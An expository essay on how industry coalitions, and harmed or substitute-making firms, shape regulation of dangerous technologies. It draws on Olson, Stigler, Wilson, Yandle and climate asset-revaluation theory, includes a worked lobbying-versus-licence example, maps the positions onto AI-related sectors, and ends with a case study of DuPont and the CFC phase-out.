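# Shifts in industry coalitions as a trigger for regulating a dangerous technology

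## Why regulation is easier when some industries want it

Governments limit dangerous technologies by banning a product, licensing its makers, taxing it, or making the makers pay for the damage. The firms that profit from the technology, its beneficiary industry, usually lobby against such limits. The public that the limits would protect is large but scattered, and seldom lobbies. Sometimes, though, other businesses support the limits. Some belong to a harmed industry, one whose revenue, asset values or supplies the technology reduces, or whose expenses it raises. Others make a substitute and would sell more of it under a ban. These businesses act as a counterweight if they organise well enough to offset the beneficiary industry's lobbying.

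Economists and political scientists have studied contests like this since at least the 1930s, mostly in everyday areas such as tariffs, trucks and barbers' licences.

### Few firms, many people

A tariff on imported goods helps the domestic firms that make those goods and costs everyone who buys them. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider judged that the interests for and against American tariffs were about equal in theory, but that almost all the pressure on Congress came from the side in favour (1935 book, quoted in Giberson 2010).

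Thirty years later, the economist Mancur Olson gave what became the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a law that benefits a large group passes, everyone in the group enjoys it, including those who did nothing. One consumer's letter or donation takes time or money and barely changes the odds. A rational member therefore leaves the work to others, and since everyone reasons the same way, nobody does it, even when all the members agree on the goal and how to reach it. Olson argued that large groups act only if something compels their members, such as compulsory union membership, or if members get a private benefit for joining, such as a professional journal.

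When an industry has only a few big firms, lobbying can be worthwhile for one of them alone. A company with a fifth of the market might collect a fifth of a favourable law's value to the industry, which may exceed the full cost of lobbying for it. If so, the company will pay for the campaign even if its competitors contribute nothing. Most industries contain few firms, and Olson thought this largely explained why business lobbies so outnumber all others. In a congressional index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than twenty members.

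He added that business as a whole organises badly because thousands of companies, like consumers, each have only a small stake in their shared interest. The National Association of Manufacturers presented itself as the voice of industry in general, but about 5 per cent of its members supplied about half its money, and it had a poor record of stopping laws it opposed. Similarly, if a dangerous technology does a little harm to every company in the economy, no company has much reason to pay for a campaign against it. Organised business opposition to the technology is more likely when the harm falls heavily on a few firms.

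In a paper on the paradox of group size, Pamela Oliver questions whether size is such a handicap. She points out that women and Black Americans have built far larger movements in the United States than Armenian-Americans have, and that a large group contains more people who might give time or money. Her argument weakens the claim about large groups but doesn't affect the claim about small ones.

### What industries want from the state

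Small groups of firms that organise easily can lobby for regulation as well as against it. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Cash subsidies are less attractive to established firms because new firms enter the industry to share the money. Established firms gain more from rules that keep rivals out, hold back substitutes or fix prices. One of his examples was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little to make it worth most voters' effort to find out which congressman was responsible.

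The railways, another of Stigler's cases, were losing short-haul business to trucks and fought back partly through state regulation. Better engines and roads had let trucks carry freight between cities in the 1920s, and by 1930 they had about 4 per cent of that traffic. Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and therefore competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the 48 states, Stigler found stricter weight limits where rail hauls were short, and so more exposed to trucks. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, which he took as a sign of the farm lobby's influence.

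Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay a more innocent explanation for these figures. Thinly populated states may have longer rail hauls, but they can also allow heavy trucks with less risk to other people, so the pattern could look the same if legislators had cared only about safety. Carrigan and Coglianese also think Stigler's language exaggerates the power of business. By the early 1980s the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that industries use regulation to protect themselves, and it had adopted environmental and consumer regulation that industry opposed.

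Clean air is an awkward case for the simple theory that small, organised groups beat large, disorganised ones. The political scientist Shep Melnick observes that the people who benefit from clean air are a large, disorganised group, while the costs tend to fall on a relatively small number of companies, so the companies should have won.

### Four kinds of regulatory politics

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, accounted for such cases in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted issues by whether a rule's benefits go to a few or to many, and whether its costs fall on a few or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982) lists the four combinations, and *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter by the Princeton political scientist Charles Cameron, gives everyday examples.

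In *client politics*, a policy benefits a few people and burdens many. American sugar growers lobby hard for price supports, while shoppers never notice the small extra cost. In *entrepreneurial politics*, a policy benefits many people and burdens a few. Predatory for-profit colleges fought the US Department of Education when it moved to cut off student loans at colleges whose graduates could not find work, and no pressure group had asked for the rule. Such a rule needs an official or a campaigner, the "entrepreneur", to take up the cause. In *interest group politics*, the benefits and burdens both fall on identifiable groups, as when unions and employers fight over workplace safety. In *majoritarian politics*, nearly everyone benefits and nearly everyone shares the burden. The creation of Social Security, the American state pension, in 1935 probably came close.

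A rule against a dangerous technology normally begins as what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. The industry that benefits from the technology would lose from the rule and the wider public would gain, but only the industry is organised. If an industry harmed by the technology joins the supporters, they gain lobbyists and campaign donations of their own, and the issue becomes interest group politics. Cameron calls manoeuvres of this sort "judo politics". For instance, American trade negotiators who wanted lower barriers designed bills that gave exporters something to win, which set exporters against the protected firms. Wilson classified issues by who gains and who loses. Cameron classifies them by who has organised, arguing that politicians can alter the costs and benefits when they draft the bill.

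Nobody seems to have measured well how much a second organised side improves a rule's chances. Cameron ranks those chances as best when only the rule's supporters have organised, somewhat worse when both sides have, and much worse when its supporters have not, but he says this is his judgement and his chart contains no data. The best study he knows of, by Paul Burstein, followed a random sample of proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990. Most failed, and no lobbying tactic predicted success. A bill's opponents need to win only once, whether in committee, in either chamber, through a veto or in the courts.

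Stigler found some evidence that organised opponents can delay regulation. Vets were the only profession in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population began licensing vets later. Delaying such a rule is easier than getting it passed. When an industry harmed by a technology opposes one that benefits from it, regulation that would probably have failed has a better chance of passing, though it may still fail.

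A further difficulty, which DeLong takes from Peter Schuck, another reviewer of Wilson's book, is that often nobody knows in advance who will bear a rule's costs and who will benefit. This is probably fairly common with new technologies. A firm that cannot tell whether it will gain or lose from a rule has little reason to support or oppose it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Businesses that want a rule rarely have to campaign alone. In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected industry to hate the costly ones, but some industry representatives feared he would get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them too, because their legal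 competitors had to shut for the day. Politicians could defend the laws in public with the Baptists' moral argument and also receive a share of the bootleggers' profits.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), made the stronger claim that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, and that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. He also showed where the groups' interests differ. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might like even better, would ruin him, so he cares far more about the details of a rule than about its principle.

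Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers (devices that clean the smoke) on every new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because a power station that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. Miners of western coal had no reason to welcome it, and in some cases neither did people who wanted clean air. An alliance between safety campaigners and an industry harmed by a technology raises the same worry, because the industry will support the limits that reduce its own losses, which may not be the ones that reduce the danger.

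### Five positions towards a dangerous technology

A business can have one of five relationships to a dangerous technology, and that relationship largely determines which rules it will want.

The *producer* sells the technology and usually resists limits, though it may welcome those that burden its rivals more. The *maker of a substitute* gains from almost any limit on sales of the technology, which is why butter producers, in Stigler's example, wanted to suppress margarine. The *payer*, such as an insurer, covers the damage, so it wants less damage or someone else to pay for it. The *customer* uses the technology in its own business and wants it cheap and dependable, so it may favour rules on quality and oppose anything that raises the price. The *owner* holds something that the technology devalues, such as land or a copyright, and this loss (an asset revaluation) can lead a previously uninvolved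 owner to lobby.

One firm can hold two positions at once. In the 1930s, for example, railways owned track that trucks made less valuable, and they also sold rail freight, the substitute for trucking. With that caveat, the historical cases and the AI sectors are grouped by position below.

| Position | Historical case | AI sector |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Makers of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer | Companies that train advanced models |
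| Maker of a substitute | Clean-energy firms; rivals of the large banks | Companies that compete with AI services |
| Payer for the damage | Those who bore the cost of smokers' illnesses | Insurers and banks |
| Customer | Businesses that bought services from the banks | Companies that use AI built by others |
| Owner of something devalued | Owners of property that climate change threatens | Publishers, musicians and film companies |

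### Triggers and preconditions

Even a strong coalition can wait years for the rule it wants. A precondition must be in place before regulation can pass, while a trigger causes it to pass at a particular moment. For example, a city's insurers might ask for sprinklers in hotels for ten years without success, until a hotel burns down and the council passes the rule within a month. The fire would be the trigger. The insurers' support might have been a precondition, if the council would otherwise have let the matter drop, or it might have made no difference.

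Yandle treated existing regulation as a balance among competing interests that lasts until an outside shock upsets it. The shocks he lists include new technology, population movements, unexpected cost changes, and new information about who gains and who loses. He had deregulation in mind, but the same shocks could presumably create a demand for rules. Cameron focuses more on what people do after the shock. A disaster draws public attention briefly, and opponents who know this call for more study until the attention fades. Campaigners who already have a workable plan can act before then, so having one ready looks rather like a precondition for regulation.

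An industry's switch to supporting regulation could be either a trigger or a precondition. It is a trigger if the rule passes when it does because the firms switched. If the firms had supported the rule for years and it passed only after a scandal, their support was at most a precondition. A long gap between the switch and the law makes it less likely that the switch was the trigger, and a crisis just before the law suggests that the crisis was. Dates cannot settle the matter alone, since firms also change sides when they see that a law is coming anyway.

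## How a firm's losses turn into lobbying, or fail to

A firm often changes sides because the value of its assets has changed, or seems about to. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) built a theory of climate politics on such changes in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*. They thought scholars of international relations had left out the owners who do not want lower emissions at all. Those scholars had mostly treated climate change as a free-riding problem, in which every country wants lower emissions but hopes that others will pay for them. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, worked to undermine the United Nations scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would be happy to see other countries cut their emissions, but cuts anywhere reduce the value of Saudi oil.

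### Owners on both sides

An asset, in their sense, is any source of income or wealth, including land, machinery and a worker's skills. *Climate-forcing assets*, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, add to global warming. *Climate-vulnerable assets*, such as coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry places, lose value because of it. With other dangerous technologies, the beneficiary industry owns the assets that cause the harm, and harmed industries own the assets exposed to it.

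Many owners hold both assets that contribute to climate change and assets that are threatened by it, and an oil rig in a hurricane zone is both at once. Colgan and colleagues therefore place owners on a spectrum by their mix of assets and how much it would cost to change it. Oil companies sit at one end, because their reserves, drilling equipment and refineries are useful only for fossil fuels. Insurers sit near the other, because they cannot easily avoid paying for storms and floods. Banks and investment funds fall in between and can sell most of what they own quickly. But a sale does not remove the political interest, because someone who buys a coal mine at full price has the same reason to oppose climate policy as the seller had.

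Asset values and policy then affect each other in a loop. A strict limit on emissions lowers an oil field's value and protects a beach hotel's, and blocking the limit does the opposite. Colgan and colleagues assume that owners of more valuable assets have more political power, because they can spend more on lobbying and because politicians hesitate to damage an important industry even when it does not lobby. Whoever gained from the last policy is therefore better placed to shape the next one, which changes asset values again. If one side stays ahead for long enough, the other may lose all its political power; otherwise, policy may swing back and forth.

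A harmed firm has the most money for lobbying before the technology has cost it much, when it also has the least reason to lobby. Once its losses are severe, it may no longer be able to afford a long campaign. The industry that benefits, however, grows richer as the technology spreads and can fight a proposed rule before the rule costs it anything.

The loop also moves issues between James Q. Wilson's four kinds of regulatory politics, which depend on whether a rule's costs and benefits fall on few people or many. Wilson took that distribution as given. In climate politics, environmental groups campaigned almost alone until the mid-1990s, and most owners of vulnerable property did not know they had anything to fear. As the costs of warming and of climate policy became clearer, owners began to organise on each side, which is interest group politics. Colgan and colleagues expect the number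 of affected owners to keep growing until the issue becomes majoritarian. If Olson was right about large groups, that could make the exposed side harder to organise, even as its total losses rise.

They describe three ways of changing sides. An owner *flips* when the balance of its own assets shifts, as when a carmaker that has invested in electric vehicles starts to support policies it used to resist. An industry association or a country *realigns* when control of it passes from one group of owners to the other. A firm *repositions* when it realizes that a rule would cost its competitors more than it would cost the firm. The firm's own stake in the danger changes only in a flip. A firm that has repositioned may lose interest in the rule as soon as its rivals catch up.

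### Fights over survival

In the theory, politics is *existential* when an owner could entirely lose something of central importance. Most economic disputes aren't existential. Wages may fall without disappearing, and if a tariff makes avocados too expensive, people will eat something else. But unchecked warming could wipe out Miami Beach or the Marshall Islands, and strict climate policy could eliminate the coal industry.

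Colgan and colleagues give the example of Bełchatów, a Polish mining town whose power stations generate a fifth of the country's electricity. The company that runs the mine and the power stations employs 8,000 people, and the rest of the town's 60,000 residents depend on it indirectly. The town venerates the patron saint of miners, and its logo is an "on" button. Colgan and colleagues expect residents to defend coal with a mixture of patriotism, populism and denial of climate science, rather than by quoting its market value.

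High stakes should make a harmed firm more willing to lobby, but they have the same effect on a beneficiary industry that a ban would destroy. One answer is to compensate that industry for its losses. Britain compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery. Colgan and colleagues point out that in the United States, bargaining failed and a civil war followed. They suggest that governments might take over the pension debts of dying coal companies.

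### Whether exposed owners act in time

The political scientist Matthew Paterson, in *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, doubts that the owners of vulnerable assets will ever matter much in climate politics. He sees little evidence that they have so far, even among insurers, but his stronger objection is about timing. Greenhouse gases take at least a decade to have their full effect, and replacing equipment is also slow. About 25 million British homes use gas for heating and cooking, and he thinks even a crash programme to replace it would take ten years or more. Owners of houses on the American coast would therefore have to demand action long before the sea reached them. At that stage they notice higher insurance bills and falling house prices, but the threat does not feel existential. Once it does, cutting emissions is too slow to save their houses.

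In the theory, asset owners also respond when their expectations about future asset values change, which partly answers Paterson's point about delay. A fund that plans to sell a beach hotel in ten years must consider what buyers will pay for it then. So the disagreement is partly about how far ahead owners look. Paterson's point also has less force for technologies that do their damage quickly and stop doing it when sales stop.

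His other main objection, which would apply to any technology, is that owners of vulnerable assets can at best keep what they have. Paterson would replace them in the theory with the owners of "climate saving assets", such as wind farms and public transport. Favourable policy helps these businesses grow, and growth gives them more to protect and more money to lobby for further favourable policy. This implies that makers of substitutes should form a stronger counterweight than owners of devalued assets. That seems right where a substitute exists, but where none does, exposed owners and those who pay for the damage may be the only businesses with a reason to support limits.

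Paterson also thinks a theory of assets leaves out too much of daily life. People will fight over meat, driving and flying because of what these mean to them, even if they own no shares in the companies involved.

### Green's third group of owners

Jessica Green, one of the theory's three originators, has since added a group much like the one Paterson wanted. In a November 2025 interview with the climate news outlet Drilled about her book *Existential Politics*, she defined existential politics as a contest among the owners of fossil, vulnerable and green assets. Green assets include solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars. A summary of the book by Champatsingh (2025), also titled *Existential Politics*, lists the loss of old assets and competition from new ones among the threats that can start such a contest.

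Green assumes that wealth brings power, so she wants governments to spend less effort on measuring and trading emissions and more on weakening fossil fuel owners and strengthening green ones. She argues that a minimum tax on multinational companies would help even if governments spent none of the revenue on the climate, because oil companies cannot lobby with money they have paid in tax. Subsidies could win over other firms to climate policy. Those firms would then ask for stricter policy, which would win over more firms, a process Green calls a "green spiral" in *It's Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters* (2026).

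Her best example shows how a spiral can stall. American buyers of electric cars could claim a $7,500 tax credit, and sales rose. When the Trump administration moved to end the credit, Ford and General Motors, which had invested in making batteries, lobbied to keep it. Congress repealed it anyway. The carmakers had switched sides, as the theory predicts, but they didn't have enough influence to save the credit.

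Carbon offsets let a company pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making its own. Green says the buyer, the seller and the firms that certify the project all want the claimed cuts to look as large as possible. "There's no constituency demanding high quality," she told Drilled. A harmed industry could be useful here even after a rule has passed, because it would lose money if the rule did not work and so would have a reason to complain.

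### Private ways out

A firm that would gain from a rule may still not lobby for it if the firm can protect itself more cheaply another way. At the end of their article, Colgan and colleagues raise the possibility that owners of threatened property might ask for protection from the damage, or compensation for it, instead of lower emissions, and that they may do so more often as the damage gets closer. In 2018, for instance, associations of Californian crab fishermen sued thirty fossil fuel companies to make them pay for harm to the state's fisheries.

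A firm can reduce its own loss in ways that leave the technology unrestricted. It might sell a licence to the company that is harming it, as some publishers have done with AI developers, or settle a lawsuit. An insurer can exclude the damage from its policies. A failing bank may get a public bailout.

In each case somebody else takes on the loss. Licence fees and settlements return part of it to the industry that benefits, which gives that industry some reason to be careful if it expects to pay for the next harm too. An exclusion leaves the loss with the insurer's customers, and a bailout leaves it with taxpayers. Exclusions and bailouts can therefore stop a loss from leading to lobbying, because they spread it from a few firms to many people.

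### One firm's choice

Some simple arithmetic shows how a private way out competes with lobbying. The figures are invented for illustration and do not describe a real firm. Suppose that a technology will cost a firm an amount *L*. What the firm can expect to gain by lobbying for a rule is:

(rise in the chance of a rule × share of *L* that the rule averts × *L*) − cost of lobbying

Suppose the loss, *L*, is $500m. If the firm lobbies alone, it spends $10m and raises the chance of a rule by five percentage points. The rule would avert 80 per cent of the loss, so the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 × $500m, or $20m, which leaves $10m after costs. The firm can instead sign a licence deal that recovers 30 per cent of the loss, or $150m, and costs $5m to negotiate. That leaves $145m, so a firm on its own will take the licence.

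Suppose there are ten such firms, and lobbying by each adds 0.05 to the chance of a rule. If all ten lobby, the chance rises by 0.5 and each firm nets $190m, more than it would get from the licence. But one firm could sign the licence while the other nine keep lobbying. It would collect its $145m and still have a 0.45 higher chance of a rule that averted 80 per cent of its remaining $350m loss, for a total of $271m.

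| What the firm does | What the other nine do | Calculation ($m) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbies | Nothing | 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 − 10 | $10m |
| Signs the licence | Nothing | 0.3 × 500 − 5 | $145m |
| Lobbies | Lobby | 0.5 × 0.8 × 500 − 10 | $190m |
| Signs the licence | Lobby | 145 + 0.45 × 0.8 × 350 | $271m |

With these numbers, every firm is better off signing, however many of the others lobby. If all ten sign, each ends up with $145m, $45m less than if all had held out. Each departure also costs every remaining firm $20m, so the coalition tends to break up.

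Even a small offer could draw firms away from lobbying. A licence that covered 5 per cent of the loss would by itself net a firm only $20m, but a firm that signed it while the nine others lobbied would expect $191m, slightly more than the $190m from joining them. If all ten firms signed for this reason, each would give up $190m for $20m.

The deal breaks up the coalition only if the firm stops lobbying once it has signed. A firm that took the original 30 per cent licence and kept lobbying with the other nine would net $275m, $4m more than if it stopped. A contract might require it to stop, or the firm might worry that the other side will not renew the licence. Even without such pressure, licensed firms have less reason to lobby. In this example, further lobbying would not be worth its cost if the licence covered more than half the loss.

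The arithmetic also treats the licence offer as fixed, but in practice the threat of a rule may produce a good offer. Some firms probably lobby for a law mainly to get better licence terms. That may be a sensible use of $10m, but it makes them unreliable allies for anyone who wants the law itself.

### Dividing the plaintiffs

Economists have found the same weakness in groups of people who sue one defendant. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, Che and Spier (2007) assume that the plaintiffs who go to trial split a fixed cost, so each plaintiff who settles leaves the others with more to pay.

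Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two plaintiffs have each suffered $50m of damage and that a trial would cost them $30m in total. If they go to court together and split the cost, each gets $35m. The defendant offers $35m to the first and only $20m to the second. The first accepts, since it would get no more from a trial. The second would then have to pay for the whole trial, leaving it with $20m, so it accepts too. The defendant pays $55m in total, but the plaintiffs could have held out for $70m if they had stayed together.

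Che and Spier prove that the total payment falls as the number of plaintiffs grows. If the same total damage and trial cost are spread over a very large number of plaintiffs, their formula gives a total payment of about $34m, and roughly three in ten plaintiffs get nothing. Plaintiffs can do even worse if the defendant approaches them one at a time.

They identify three remedies: the plaintiffs can agree to be bound by a single vote, make payments to each other, or promise to refuse any offer that treats them unequally. Each has a rough equivalent for harmed firms. For example, a trade association could negotiate one licence for all its members, or the firms with the most to lose could pay the others to stay in the campaign. Lobbying coalitions are harder to hold together in one respect, because a firm that signs a licence still benefits if the others win their rule, whereas a plaintiff who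 settles gives up any share of a later award.

### How realistic the numbers are

The lone firm's odds are close to what research has found. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) studied 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. She estimated that a group lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3m to change a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. At that rate $10m buys at most four points, so the five in the example is slightly high. Lobbying still returned 137 to 152 per cent on average, because the typical policy was worth over $500m to the group concerned.

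The ten-firm coalition is a much more optimistic case. One problem is that lobbyists work against each other, and Kang estimates that competing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effects. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, the economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author calculated that all the lobbying, on both sides, lowered the bill's chances from 55 to 42 per cent. emLab, a research group that took part in the study, adds that lobbying had diminishing returns, so a tenth firm's $10m would probably buy less than the first firm's.

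In the example, the joint campaign beats the licence only if it raises the chance of a rule by at least about 39 percentage points. If it raised the chance by only 25 points, each firm would net $90m, and all ten would do better with the licence even if they trusted each other completely. Many real coalitions may fail because a deal is worth more to their members than the campaign, not because the members betray one another.

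The Waxman–Markey study found that firms expecting to gain from the bill outspent those expecting to lose, but the expected losers had more influence on its chances of passing. An industry harmed by a technology may therefore have to spend considerably more to win a limit than its opponents spend to block it. emLab suggests narrowing this gap by giving free permits to carefully chosen firms, so that they have less reason to fight the bill.

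### What holds a coalition together

Firms that already belong to a trade association can mobilise sooner. Colgan and colleagues expect owners to mobilise first where an institution already brings them together, since they don't have to build one. In Kang's data, every energy company among the 55 biggest lobbying spenders belonged to at least one association. An association can also be harder to leave if its members agree to negotiate together. But a broad association may contain firms on both sides of an issue. Pacific Gas and Electric and Exelon, two American power companies, left the US Chamber of Commerce over its conduct on climate change.

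Firms whose assets cannot be sold or moved are likely to stay in a threatened business longer. A fund can sell its shares within days, whereas a fishing port cannot move. If a firm cannot leave and nobody will offer it a licence, lobbying may be its only option. Such firms should be the most dependable members of a coalition, though the harm may also impoverish them fastest.

Dependence on the beneficiary industry, by contrast, discourages lobbying. A firm that buys something essential from the companies harming it may fear that they will cut it off or raise their prices if it lobbies against them. In the example, lobbying alone brings in only $10m, which a 2 per cent chance of losing business worth $500m would cancel out. Retaliation can also come from a government that favours the technology. Either kind is easier to inflict on one firm than on ten, so a firm afraid to lobby under its own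 name may be willing to pay an association to do it.

Whether a firm lobbies depends on how much it thinks it is losing. With the odds in the example, a firm that put its loss below $250m would not lobby, even if it were actually losing $500m. Uncertainty therefore helps the beneficiary industry. According to Colgan and colleagues, owners of fossil fuel assets were at first content to cast doubt on climate science, which kept the owners of vulnerable property from realising they were under threat. Firms can act on their losses more easily once they have put a number on them. In 2015, the consumer goods company Unilever estimated that the effects of climate change on its supply chain were costing it €300m a year.

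## Producers that gained from a ban: CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and cleaned circuit boards. They are cheap, don't burn and aren't poisonous. The American chemical company DuPont sold them under the name Freon. By the mid-1970s, it owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for about twelve years, then asked governments to impose some.

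### From denial to a phase-out

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and can damage crops and marine life.

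The industry attacked the theory in full-page newspaper advertisements, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes an advertisement of 30 June 1975 in which DuPont promised to stop making any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard. But about two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

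Some of DuPont's customers were the first to abandon CFCs. In June 1975 SC Johnson, which made household sprays, announced that it would stop using them, and several competitors followed. CFC releases from spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). This drop came before the federal ban on most CFC sprays, which three agencies ordered in March 1978 and phased in between October 1978 and April 1979.

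The ban hurt American producers but not their European competitors. ICI in Britain and Atochem in France could still sell CFCs for spray cans, while American factories had lost a large market and were left with spare capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the global market. CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together CFC producers and the companies that bought from them. The Alliance soon had little to do, because Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, did not want new rules. The National Academy of Sciences also cut its forecast of ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont, which had already identified several possible substitutes,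 stopped working on them.

In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about its cause, but it alarmed the public and the EPA.

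In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to estimate how rising CFC production would affect the ozone layer. Demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had by then made up for the lost American spray market. Nearly every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss, and DuPont's senior managers accepted that production should stay at its existing level. The Alliance endorsed international limits that September. DuPont had helped persuade the Alliance to do so, and waited for that announcement before making its own.

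In a statement sent with a letter dated 26 September 1986, DuPont supported a United Nations agreement to limit worldwide CFC emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current levels and was concerned only about growth. It also said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if someone provided the incentives, which undercut the old argument that nothing could replace CFCs.

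The US government asked for a 95 per cent cut by the end of the century, while European producers would accept only limits that left room for growth. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 per cent from 1993 and another 30 per cent from 1998. This was more than DuPont wanted, and the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quoted its spokeswoman as saying there was no need for cuts.

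On 15 March 1988 NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, with a target date of 2000. A Harvard Business School case study treats this as the company's turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe date it to 1986, because a cap on a growing market already meant customers would have to look for substitutes.

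### What DuPont stood to gain

According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, and their profit margins were below average. Giving them up would not threaten DuPont's survival the way a ban on coal would threaten a coal company's.

Producers stood to earn better margins on the substitutes than on CFCs. The substitutes required difficult chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep out small competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe say the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, although DuPont's spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that they would cost two to five times as much. At five times the price, a company could sell a third of its old volume and still take in two-thirds more revenue. Customers would probably pay, because the coolant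 makes up very little of a refrigerator's price.

DuPont also had a head start on substitutes. According to Falkner, it spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s. In 1980 it patented a process for making HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and car air conditioners. It revived the research in 1986 and committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* counts more than 20 patent applications around the time of the Montreal Protocol. It also quotes the head of the Freon division describing "a billion-pound market" in 1988, presumably meaning pounds of chemicals.

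While CFCs stayed cheap, however, hardly anyone would buy the substitutes, so DuPont needed a rule to create the market. A purely American rule would have let its European competitors keep their sales, as had happened in 1978, and would probably have been stricter than an international one. In 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The EPA later pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty to thirty. Before DuPont supported the final treaty, US officials had to assure it that European producers would gain no advantage.

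The evidence is against some sceptics' claim that the producers invented the ozone scare because their CFC patents were expiring. CFCs date from the 1920s, so any original patents would have run out long before 1986. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision. The producers had also spent a decade trying to discredit the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

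### Why DuPont changed its position

Maxwell and Briscoe stress profit, which accounts well for DuPont's preference for a treaty. It also fits DuPont's conduct in 1991, when the company had substitutes to sell and its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. But profit does not explain the timing. Margins on CFCs had been thin since the late 1970s, and DuPont had its patent on HFC-134a by 1980, yet it dropped the research soon afterwards. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves think the treaty also needed scientific knowledge and the political pressure that the ozone hole created.

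*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) argues that the main influence was a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials who won over the US government and DuPont. The timing fits this account, since DuPont made its announcement in March 1988, nine days after the panel's report. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true, but the company had thought through the commercial side two years earlier.

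Science is a weaker explanation for DuPont's shift in 1986. The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, and DuPont itself stated that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over the previous twenty years. Steed and McFarland's forecasts gave managers a reason to worry about CFC growth, but ICI and Atochem had access to much the same research and kept resisting regulation.

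The threat of American regulation better explains the industry's shift in 1986. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. The pressure continued during the treaty talks. Senators introduced two ozone bills in 1987, and the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, told Congress that the bills had helped him. Voters seem to have mattered less. In an American poll in the winter of 1987–88, cited by Dialogue Earth, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems.

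The threat explains less about DuPont's 1988 decision to phase out CFCs, since the company could have defended the 50 per cent cut that governments had just agreed. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont officials expected the new findings to bring stricter rules anyway. One of its vice-presidents also argued that a competitor would get the credit if DuPont did not announce a phase-out first.

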